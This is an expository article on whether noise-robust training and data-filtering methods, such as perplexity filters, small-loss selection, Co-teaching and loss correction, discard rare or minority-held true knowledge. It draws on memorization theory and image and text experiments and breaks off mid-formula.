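# Do noise-robust training methods erase rare but correct knowledge from models?

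## Rare facts, minority claims and errors as a training pipeline sees them

A noise-robust method is any step in training a machine-learning model, or in cleaning its data, that limits the influence of wrong data. Developers use such steps because web text and human-made labels contain mistakes, and models learn many of them. Almost no pipeline can check each statement against the world, so pipelines rely on stand-ins for truth, such as how probable a model finds a statement, how many other documents repeat it, or how many annotators chose the same label. A correct statement that few people have written down, or that most sources contradict, can score as badly on these tests as a false one. Pipelines can also discard most of their source text; DCLM-Baseline, an open data set for training language models, keeps about 1% of the web archive Common Crawl (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026, *A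 Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*).

### Loss and perplexity

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to bring down its average loss. Loss is the model's penalty on an example. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on a text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that text:

loss(x) = −log p(x)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard objective of pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text, as the average negative log probability the model assigns to texts from the training distribution. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a text with probability 1, 0.693 for one with probability 0.5 and 4.605 for one with probability 0.01, whether or not the text is true.

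Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 20. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes the training of a code-completion model, reports filtering the data separately for each model family because the same sample gets different perplexities under different base models.

One filter drops the 5% of samples with the lowest perplexity, which it treats as material the model has already mastered, and the 5% with the highest, which it treats as more likely to contain errors. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) uses a small statistical model to score documents and discards everything above a perplexity threshold, in order to remove garbled extractions and badly encoded text. Both aims are sensible, but both filters rely only on the perplexity score.

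Averaging over a whole document reduces a filter's effect on single claims. Suppose a fluent document of 500 tokens has an average loss of 3, or a perplexity of 20.1. If one token names an unexpected culprit or date and has a loss of 10 instead of 3, the perplexity rises to about 20.4, which is too small a change to matter at any realistic threshold. A document-level filter therefore threatens an unusual claim mainly when the people who make it also write in dialect or specialist notation, or publish in journals that were badly scanned. Methods that score single labels or short answers don't average over a long text, so they don't protect unusual claims in this way.

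### Label noise and the methods against it

Label noise means wrong labels or wrong statements mixed into training data. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) sets out a standard notation for classifiers, in which η with the subscripts y and ŷ is the probability that an example whose correct label is y is labeled ŷ instead. The corruption rate of y is the sum of these probabilities over all the wrong labels. If 8% of lobster photographs are labeled "crab" and 2% are labeled "shrimp", the corruption rate for lobsters is 10%.

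Researchers commonly also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the correct label, not on the individual example. Every lobster photograph is then equally likely to be mislabeled. This assumption fits accidental slips, but it fits badly when many writers share a false belief, because they produce a coherent error, a false claim that appears in the same form throughout the data.

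The methods themselves fall into a few families:

- Removal discards suspect examples, as in small-loss selection, which trains only on the examples with the lowest current loss and treats the rest as mislabelled.
- Down-weighting keeps every example but shrinks the contribution of suspect ones to training.
- Relabelling swaps a suspect label for the one that the method expects to be right, a step that the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls refurbishment.
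- Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated documents, which *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) justifies by the need for diversity, though it also changes how often each claim appears.
- Pruning means either training on a chosen subset of the examples (data pruning) or removing weights or other parts from a trained model (network pruning).

The categories of noise-robust methods overlap. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), for example, treats selection as a special case of reweighting. It also warns that the small-loss rule "may bias toward easy examples".

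Hard examples are common because most large data sets have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example or fact that are each rare but together make up much of the data. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace the formal version of this idea to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, who modelled each class as a mixture of a few common subpopulations and many rare ones. A model can often get examples from the rare subpopulations right only by memorizing them.

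Facts on the web follow the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for "Where was Dante born?" The accuracy of BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% to above 55% as that count went from ten to ten thousand.

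### Four kinds of example with high loss

A rare fact is a true claim that few documents mention and none dispute. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example. Einstein's appears in many places, while another person's may appear once, in an obituary. Before a model has learned that one date, it can do little better than spread its probability evenly over the year, which gives the correct date a loss of ln 365, or 5.90. If the obituary misprints the date, the loss on the misprint is the same.

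That misprint is the kind of error noise-robust methods are meant to catch. Li and colleagues use two pictures from an image data set to show how similar an error and a rare but correct example can be. One shows a correctly labelled lobster that is hard to recognise against a cluttered background. The other shows a crab labelled "lobster". The model needs to learn the first example better, while the second needs a new label, but Li and colleagues argue that theory often treats them as the same problem and that practice ends up "filtering rare-but-valid samples as outliers".

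A minority-held true claim appears in fewer sources than a rival false one. Around 1980, for example, nearly all medical writing blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and the few physicians who blamed a bacterium were right. The loss on an unfamiliar birthday is high because the model has learned little about it, but the loss on a minority claim is high because the model has learned a lot about the question, mostly from sources that state the rival. More training can bring the loss on the birthday close to zero, since the data contains no competing claim, while the loss on the minority claim stays high as long as the rival keeps appearing in similar contexts.

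The remaining kind is differences of taste or values, where no answer is wrong. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines human label variation as annotators choosing different labels for valid reasons, and annotation error as choosing a label for invalid reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) makes the same distinction, counting a misclick or a misread instruction as an error, and argues that treating all disagreement as error narrows the range of values a data set could record.

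Such disagreement is frequent in preference data, the pairs of answers with a label for the better one that developers use to align models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one such data set, MultiPref, and on 24% in another, HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. In one pair, a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer both address whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. If three out of four annotators prefer the short answer and a model reproduces that split, each vote for the short answer has a loss of 0.288 and the one vote for the long answer has a loss of 1.386. A filter that treats high loss as a sign of error would remove the fourth annotator's vote, even though it reflects a difference in taste. The original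 public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement.

### One claim in ninety documents, its rival in ten

Suppose that 100 documents answer the same question. Ninety give answer A, ten give answer B, and nothing else about the documents separates the two groups. If a model gives A the probability p and B the rest, its average loss is

−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is smallest at p = 0.9, where it equals 0.325. A more confident model does worse. At p = 0.99 the average is 0.470, because the loss on the ten documents with answer B becomes very large. Ordinary training thus pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data. Kalai and colleagues give a more general version of the argument. If a model's probabilities above some threshold were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would reduce the loss, so training that has reached a minimum should leave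 little such mismatch.

This match is called calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on certain days, and it rains on about 30% of them. The comparison holds for a language model only if its corpus is accurate, because the model learns from what people wrote, while the forecaster learns from the weather itself. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that base models may replicate the factual errors in large corpora.

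At the best setting, answer A has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and answer B a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.303. These losses don't depend on which answer is true. A filter that drops everything with a loss above 1 removes ten errors if A is true, but if B is true, it removes every correct document and keeps ninety false ones. Any other threshold that separates the two groups also drops B.

Gentler methods have the same problem. If a pipeline weights each document by the probability the model gives its answer, the ninety documents that give A count for 81 and the ten that give B count for 1, so B's share of the training signal falls from 10% to 1.2%. Relabelling by the model's top answer would turn the ten into further copies of A. If the pipeline removes the ten, a model trained on the rest can reach zero loss on this question, so the developer's training curve improves whether A or B is true.

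Loss partly reflects whether dissenting documents agree with each other. If the ten dissenting documents gave ten different answers, each answer would have a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.605. A threshold of 3 would remove them but keep a minority that agreed on one answer. However, counts alone cannot show which answer is right, so the threshold would also remove a single correct document among nine with different mistakes, and keep an error that all ten shared.

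Real models need not match frequencies exactly. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) takes a model that "merely reproduces training frequencies" as a neutral baseline and tests whether trained models favour correct solutions more than it would. They did not when the errors in the study's main corpora followed coherent false rules. Real documents also differ in source and style, so a model can learn that B appears in one kind of text and A in another. The loss on B may then be low in the kind of text where B appears. The example assumes that such cues are missing or that the method ignores them.

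### Three senses of "erase"

A training method can erase a claim by removing it from the data, by producing a model that does not retain it, or by producing a model that retains it but does not output it. Each outcome can occur without the others, so they need different tests.

Kandpal and colleagues tested how deleting training documents affects what a model can answer. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained a second model after removing all the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions about rare facts, which had few relevant documents, because the first model had mostly failed to answer them anyway.

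Larger models encode more facts, so training could erase more from them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Rarity affected recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the first group and 63.3% from the second. Pipelines tend to keep Wikipedia, so these rates probably overstate how well the models do on facts that appear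 only in obscure documents.

A fact can seem to be gone from a model's outputs when the model still encodes it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three open models to judge whether a candidate answer was correct. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any score based on the models' output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average, with the gap ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

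Most studies of noise-robust methods measure only one of these outcomes. Some count what a filter discarded but never train a model on the remaining data. Others train a model and ask it questions, but Calderon and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a fact that is missing from the model from one that the model fails to recall.

Many studies report only average accuracy, which can hide how training affects rare facts, minority claims and errors. If rare facts and minority-held true claims make up 0.5% of a test, and accuracy on them drops from 60% to zero, the average falls by 0.3 percentage points. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), three methods for detecting label noise agreed on 7,598 suspect apps out of 870,514. Dropping those apps from the training data lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well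 it ranks apps removed from Google Play above those that stayed, by 0.0003 from a baseline of about 0.79. A diagnostic limited to the suspect apps showed an effect that the overall score did not. Dropping every app flagged by any of the methods lowered AUC by 0.0228, which the study attributes to losing useful information along with the noise.

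## Why learning rare cases requires memorizing them

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model trained on long-tailed data must memorize some rare cases to come close to the best possible accuracy. The labels of these cases can't be predicted from the rest of the data, and nothing in the data shows which of the cases will come up again.

### How to measure memorization

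Memorization here concerns labels, not the word-for-word reproduction of a text. Take a training algorithm A, a data set S and one example in it, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. Train many models on S, and many more on S without that example. The memorization score is the difference in how often the two groups give xᵢ the label yᵢ:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without example i]

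Suppose 95% of the models trained on a photograph of a half-hidden lobster label it "lobster", but only 15% of the models trained without it do. Its memorization score is the difference, 0.80. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when the score passes some fixed level, such as 0.5. An ordinary lobster photograph scores near zero because models can learn to label it correctly from the other lobster photographs. A crab labelled "lobster" can score as high as the half-hidden lobster because the score is based on agreement with the given label, whether or not that label is correct.

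Averaged over a training set, the score equals the gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data. A model that fits all its training labels and gets 75% of new cases right has an average score of about 0.25. Feldman notes that image and text classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training data but get only 50–80% of test cases right, so they must memorize a lot.

### The cost of getting a seen case wrong

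Feldman's model divides the data into N subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. Members of a subpopulation share a label. A subpopulation's frequency is the probability that a new example comes from it. The learner is given n examples and the range of values that frequencies tend to take, but not the frequency of any particular subpopulation.

If a trained model has the wrong label for a subpopulation, it repeats the mistake whenever a member turns up, so the mistake costs exactly that subpopulation's frequency. The learner can only estimate this frequency from the data. Feldman's bound adds up the estimates:

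error ≥ optimum + Σ τₗ × (number of subpopulations seen l times that the model gets wrong)

The optimum is the lowest expected error that any learner could reach from the same data. It is above zero because no learner can know the labels of subpopulations it has never seen. The weight τₗ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared l times in n examples:

τₗ = E[αˡ⁺¹(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ˡ] / E[αˡ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ˡ]

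Both averages are over the possible frequencies α. The term αˡ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ˡ is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly l times, so frequencies that make that count more likely get more weight.

*Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (Assylbekov and Takhanov, October 2026) corrects this formula. Frequencies must sum to 1, so the counts of other subpopulations also provide information about a given subpopulation's frequency, but Feldman's weight does not account for them. In a counterexample with three subpopulations and three draws, the formula gives a subpopulation seen once an expected frequency of 0.3317. The true value is 0.3302 if both remaining draws came from the same other subpopulation.

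Assylbekov and Takhanov built a series of cases with a much larger gap, in which the formula overstates the loss of accuracy by a factor that grows exponentially with n, reaching about 1,235 at n = 32. Those cases need a different set of frequencies for each n, and both the loss given by the formula and the true loss shrink to zero as n grows. The corrected bound keeps Feldman's reasoning but estimates each frequency from the whole sample. Failing to fit a seen example still reduces accuracy, and Feldman's simpler weight may be a good approximation for a fixed long-tailed distribution.

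The weight that matters most for rare cases is τ₁, which applies to singletons, the subpopulations seen exactly once. Feldman gives a lower bound for large n and N:

τ₁ ≥ W / 5n

W is the share of all data that comes from subpopulations with frequencies between 1/3n and 2/n. For any frequency α in that range, α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is at least 1/5n, so the numerator is at least W/5nN. The denominator is at most the average frequency, 1/N, so the fraction is at least W/5n, which is the bound.

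Singletons therefore matter when much of the data comes from subpopulations that would each appear about once in a sample of size n. If the data has only very common subpopulations and extremely rare ones, with a wide enough gap in frequency between them, a model can ignore every singleton with almost no loss of accuracy.

Many real data sets have no such gap. Feldman considers a Zipf distribution, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i, with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error. With ten classes, a model that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimal error, which is about 15%. This figure is an estimate rather than a guarantee because the calculation uses the uncorrected weight.

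### Useful singletons, outliers and mislabelled examples

To illustrate the learner's difficulty, Feldman considers data in which half of all cases come from subpopulations of frequency 1/n and half from subpopulations of frequency 1/n². With n = 10,000, there are 5,000 subpopulations of the more frequent kind and 50 million of the rarer kind. A sample of 10,000 cases would contain about 1,840 singletons from the more frequent group and about 5,000 from the rarer one.

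The 1,840 examples account for 18.4% of future cases, and the 5,000 outliers together account for 0.005%. A learner given these frequencies could skip the outliers and lose almost nothing. But all 6,840 examples occur once in the sample, so a learner that has only the sample can't use counts to tell the two groups apart. To get the 18.4% right, it has to memorize the outliers too.

Mislabelled singletons look the same as correctly labelled ones, because the sample contains no second member of the subpopulation to contradict the label. Feldman shows that fitting a singleton's label is still the best strategy as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. The increase in expected error from not fitting it is proportional to the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. The computer scientist Yang Liu later extended this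 analysis of noisy labels.

When a mislabeled example belongs to a well-populated subpopulation, a model can learn the correct label from the other members, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful. A noise-robust method can catch this kind of error with little risk of erasing rare knowledge.

Li and colleagues list two assumptions behind the theory: the algorithm cannot reliably tell atypical examples from noise, and the noise rate is low. The first is reasonable if the learner has only a single label for each example. A second annotator or an independent source could show whether an atypical example is mislabeled.

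### An example with 736 singletons

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, and 2,000 subpopulations each have a frequency of 1/10,000. Together they make up 20% of the data. The other 80% comes from subpopulations so large that the model learns them easily. The chance that one of the 2,000 appears exactly once is

n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ 0.368

About 736 of them are therefore singletons, another 736 do not appear at all, and 528 appear at least twice. Each singleton makes up one in 10,000 future cases, so the 736 together make up 7.4% of future cases.

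Now suppose a tenth of the singletons' labels are wrong, the task has ten classes, and a model without a memorized label guesses at random. A model that memorizes a singleton's wrong label misclassifies the whole subpopulation that singleton came from. The table shows the errors for four ways of treating the singletons.

| Treatment of the 736 singletons | Errors on them, as a share of all future cases |
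|---|---|
| Memorize every label | 0.74% |
| Memorize none | 6.62% |
| Drop exactly the 74 wrong labels, memorize the rest | 0.66% |
| Drop the 74 wrong labels and 74 correct ones | 1.32% |

Memorizing everything, errors included, avoids almost six percentage points of error. A perfect filter would improve on that by less than a tenth of a point, because dropping a wrong label only gives the model a one-in-ten chance of guessing right. Dropping a correct label replaces a certain right answer with the same one-in-ten chance. A filter therefore improves accuracy only if more than nine in ten of the singletons it drops are mislabeled. If only half of them are, the filter nearly doubles the error.

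These figures depend on how well the model can guess labels it hasn't memorized. With two classes, memorizing none of the labels gives an error of 3.68% instead of 6.62%, and a filter helps if more than half of its flags are correct. If the model could use the rest of the data to guess 95% of the singletons correctly, ignoring their labels would give an error of 0.37%, compared with 0.74% for memorizing them. Memorizing helps most with facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern.

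Limiting memorization also hurts small groups more than large ones. Feldman compares two groups that each have 5,000 subpopulations, one with 50,000 examples and one with 10,000. He estimates that capping every memorization score at 0.5 would add about 1.5 percentage points of error in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one.

### Tests on images

Computing memorization scores directly requires retraining without each example in turn, which takes millions of training runs for a data set of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores with far fewer runs. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so that every example was present for some models and absent for others. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on an example estimates its memorization score. The same comparison on a test picture estimates the example's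 influence on that picture. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but it appeared even though the memorized group included the outliers and mislabelled pictures that a cleaning step would want to remove.

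Feldman and Zhang also looked for the theory's most direct prediction, a memorized training example that helps the model with one particular test case. They searched for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 0.15. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 2.9% of the test set, and most of these test pictures depended on a single training picture.

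The 1,015 pairs found in CIFAR-100 each link a training picture to a test picture that relied on it. Retraining the model without those training pictures, about 2% of the training set, lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the data sets. Feldman and Zhang report that influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. Remembering a near-copy of a test image is weak evidence about rare knowledge. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs of training and test images mostly showed similar but separate scenes.

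More recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether memorization helps. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training picture an additional random label and trained a small add-on to predict it from the network's internal features. If the add-on succeeds, the features identify individual pictures. They then penalized the network for producing such features. On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but on CIFAR-100 even a weak penalty lowered it.

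The ImageNet gain is consistent with Feldman's bound, which compares a model with the best possible learner, not with the same model before a change. A network can use capacity on details of individual pictures that are irrelevant to their labels. The gain does show that reducing memorization does not always lower average accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how sparsely the training data samples the cases the model has to learn.

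### Tests on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test with DistilBERT, a small language model, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They estimated from a single trained model how much its confidence in an example's label would fall if that example counted slightly less in training, which avoided retraining the model thousands of times.

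The examples with the highest scores were unusual but mostly understandable. Among negative film reviews, 36% of the phrases in the most memorized tenth were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall and 15% in the least memorized tenth. Many of these reviews praised something before condemning the film. In the sentence task, one highly memorized example required the model to treat a man playing a keyboard as playing the piano, a pairing of words that occurred only twice in the training data. A filter for labels at odds with the wording would probably flag such examples, even though their labels are correct.

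On the film reviews, removing the most memorized 30% of the training data lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 points for removing a random 30%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. These are small classification tasks with few labels, so they support the theory for unusual phrasing more than for obscure facts. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the with-and-without comparison to models that predict text, and measures how much more accurately they predict a document's tokens after training on it.

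Predicting text may also require a model to retain more than labels. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) examines when accurate learning requires memorizing the data itself. It builds on earlier proofs that such memorization can be necessary when the data has many yes-or-no features and the learner sees only one relevant example.

### Rare cases in new combinations

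In Feldman's model, memorizing a rare case helps only when another member of the same subpopulation appears at test time. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) showed that memorization can also help with combinations that were not in the training data.

The proof concerns a linear model, which adds up the contributions of the features present in each example. Some features are common and many are rare. If the rare features are rare enough, most examples contain at most one of them. The model learns the contributions of the common features from the many examples that contain no rare ones. In an example with one rare feature, whatever the common features don't explain must be the rare feature's contribution. A model that fits its training data exactly can therefore learn a rare feature from a single example, and then handle examples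 that combine two such features.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that had to add up the values of three pictures. Most of the pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets. Each of these ten had an assigned value from 0 to 9 and appeared once in training. Every test case contained two of them, a combination the networks had never seen.

Memorization helped only the networks whose design let them reuse what they had memorized. Three networks that processed each of the three pictures separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18 when they memorized the training data. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, prevented memorization and raised their test losses to between 0.64 and 2.87, although their training losses stayed below 0.06. A fourth network, which mixed the pictures from its first layer, had a test loss of about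 23 either way.

The test reused the same ten pictures, so it measured how well the model recombined familiar examples rather than how well it recognized new ones. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that memorizing rare features can hurt when they are mislabelled. A model that learns a wrong value from a mislabelled example can carry the error into every combination that includes that example.

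### Disputed claims and actual filters

Feldman's argument gives a good reason to keep rare facts, but little reason to keep true claims that only a minority holds. A birthday printed in one obituary is like a singleton, because the printed date is more likely to be right than any other single date.

The case of the ten documents that contradict ninety others is different. If the learner assumes that most labels are right, fitting the ten is not the best strategy, even if they are correct. The theory allows for scattered label errors, but it assumes that the most likely label is usually the true one, and that assumption fails when most of the sources share the same error.

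The bound also describes the error added by not memorizing, which is different from the error added by a particular filter. The damage a filter does depends on how many correct singletons it removes and whether the model could infer their labels from the remaining data. A filter that removes only copies of the same advertisement could delete a large part of a corpus without removing any singletons. Feldman's learner also has unlimited capacity, so memorizing an outlier does it no harm, but a language model can store only so many facts, and a useless one may displace a useful one.

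## Discarding and correcting suspect labels in image classification

Image classification is convenient for studying label noise because researchers can start from a data set with mostly correct labels, change a known share of them, and check which examples a method discards. Most methods either drop the examples with suspect labels or change how those labels count in training. Both use the other examples as evidence about which labels are wrong. While a common kind of picture has hundreds of similar examples, a rare kind may have none to compare it with.

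### Small-loss selection

*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes small-loss selection as widely adopted, and *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) lists three methods that use it: MentorNet, Co-teaching and DivideMix. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, set out a version that many later methods build on. It trains two networks side by side and repeats three steps for each small batch of examples:

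1. Each network computes its loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network picks the fraction R of the batch with the lowest losses.
3. Each network updates its parameters on the examples that the other one picked.

The fraction shrinks during the first ten epochs, or passes through the data, and then stays fixed:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

T is the epoch number and τ is the share of wrong labels, which the developer has to know or estimate. With 20% noise and batches of 128, each network keeps about 115 examples per batch in the fifth epoch. From the tenth epoch on, it keeps about 102 and drops 26.

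The method works because networks first fit patterns that many examples share, and only later memorize labels that go against those patterns. Early in training, a picture of a crab labelled "lobster" has a high loss because the network has already learned from the other crab pictures. If the method drops that picture soon enough, the network never memorizes the wrong label.

The second network limits the damage from picking wrong labels. A single network that picked a wrong label would train on it, which would lower that label's loss and make the network more likely to pick it again. Two networks with different starting parameters make partly different mistakes, so exchanging picks slows this cycle.

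Co-teaching can improve accuracy substantially. When Han and colleagues randomly replaced half of the labels in MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, Co-teaching reached 91% accuracy on the test set, compared with 66% for ordinary training. With 20% noise, the figures were 97% and 94%. All the data sets in the study had roughly equal numbers of examples in each class.

Even when the fixed quota equals the number of wrong labels, the method discards one correctly labelled example for every mislabelled one it keeps. The number of wrong labels also varies between batches. A batch of 128 from data with 20% noise has about 26 on average. If the quota is set to that average, a batch with only 20 loses at least six correctly labelled examples, even if the network ranks every example perfectly. The method removes the correctly labelled examples with the highest loss, so rare ones are among the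 first discarded.

### Correct examples that the rule leaves out

In their paper on small-loss selection, *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) write that networks "ignore some clean examples with large losses", and that these examples are critical for performance on new data. A correct example from an underrepresented group can have a high loss simply because the method has not selected it yet. If the method drops an example in one epoch, the example gets no training, so its loss tends to stay high and the method drops it again in the next.

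To measure the effect, Xia and colleagues removed 99% of the training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and added label noise. These five digits then made up about 1% of the training set, but only 0.05% to 0.12% of the examples that Co-teaching selected. The test set still contained all ten digits in equal numbers, so Co-teaching was discarding most of the training examples of the digits that made up half of the test.

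Their remedy replaces the current loss with a different score:

score = average loss over recent epochs − bonus for being selected seldom

The method gives a larger bonus to examples it has rarely selected, so it eventually selects them. If an example's loss then falls, it remains selected. This raised the share of the five rare digits among the selected examples to between 0.32% and 0.60%, though they were still underrepresented. At the lowest noise level, it improved test accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points over the other selection methods.

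Xia and colleagues keep the bonus small because mislabelled examples are also rarely selected, and a network that trains on them can memorize them. They expect the loss to fall more slowly on a wrong label than on a correct one, because other examples contradict the wrong label. That reasoning doesn't cover an error that no other example contradicts, such as a misprinted birthday. Once the network trained on it, the loss would fall as fast as it would for a correct birthday.

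More recent tests on medical images show how complete the loss can be. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on seven data sets. One data set, DermaMNIST, has 7,008 training pictures of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. The researchers changed 20% of the labels, choosing each wrong label based on which classes a trained model easily confused. This is closer to human error than random replacement.

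Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled pictures of the largest class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled picture of two rare classes. Its accuracy on both was zero. These pictures had higher losses than most of the mislabelled pictures in the data set, so no loss threshold could have kept them while removing most of the mislabelled ones.

With 20% noise, Co-teaching's weakness was visible in its average accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 80% for ordinary training. With 50% noise, Co-teaching had the higher average, 66% compared with 55%, but this hid its worse accuracy in most classes other than the largest.

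Skin lesion classes differ in difficulty as well as size, so Ma and colleagues ran a second experiment to isolate the effect of size. They took PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes of similar size, and cut it down so that the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. On the original set with 20% noise, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. On the cut-down set it still had higher overall accuracy, 88% to 83%, but did worse on the minority classes. The same happened with DISC, which also relabels some of the examples it rejects. The tissue types were the same in both versions, so the imbalance is the likely cause.

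A third method, CDR, kept every example and instead restrained the parameters it classified as unimportant for fitting correct labels. CDR beat ordinary training in every class of the cut-down set, and in every class of DermaMNIST at 20% noise. Protecting a model from wrong labels therefore doesn't have to reduce its accuracy on rare classes, at least when noise is low. At 50% noise on DermaMNIST, CDR's accuracy fell in every class, to 58% overall.

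These experiments concern rare classes, which are the easiest kind of rarity to notice because a developer can count the selected examples with each label and see that a class has disappeared. A rare subpopulation inside a common class, such as lobsters seen from below, has no label of its own. If a method discarded all the pictures of such a subpopulation, the class's count and accuracy would not change much.

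### Loss correction

Dropping an example discards its label entirely. Loss correction keeps the example and changes the penalty, using an estimate of how often each label is wrong. The estimate is a matrix T, whose entries give the probability that an example with one correct label carries another label in the data. If ℓ is the list of losses the model would have under each possible label, the corrected losses are

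ℓ_corrected = T⁻¹ · ℓ

With two classes and the same probability e of a flip in either direction, this becomes

corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss on the given label − e · loss on the other label] / (1 − 2e)

At a flip rate of 30%, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss on the given label minus 0.75 times the loss on the other one. If the correct label is "cat", the given label is "cat" in 70% of cases and "dog" in 30%. On average, the "dog" terms cancel and exactly the loss on "cat" remains. With enough labels, minimizing the corrected loss therefore minimizes the loss the model would have had on clean data.

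The cancellation needs many labels. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) examines what happens when an input has only a few. It builds on Feldman's bound and analyses each input separately, according to how many copies of it the training set contains. These copies can also be very similar pictures, each labelled independently.

Liu assumes that a large network trained on noisy labels reproduces their proportions. If two of three copies say "cat", the model answers "cat" two thirds of the time. Loss correction has the same effect as changing that proportion before the network memorizes it. With equal flip rates, if a share p of the copies has the correct label, the model learns to give the correct answer with probability

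(p − e) / (1 − 2e)

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. At a 30% flip rate, a share of two thirds becomes 0.92, while a share of one third becomes 0.08. Correction thus pushes the share further toward the majority label among the copies, which lowers the error if most of the labels are right and raises it if most are wrong.

Liu turned this into two theorems for two-class problems. For an input with l copies, correction gives a lower error than memorizing the noisy labels with probability at least

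1 − exp(−2l(½ − e)²)

The theorem leaves aside inputs whose labels all agree. At a 30% flip rate, the formula guarantees a probability of at least 0.86 for 25 copies and more than 0.999 for 100. The second theorem gives a minimum probability that correction does worse:

(1/√(2l)) · exp(−l · D)

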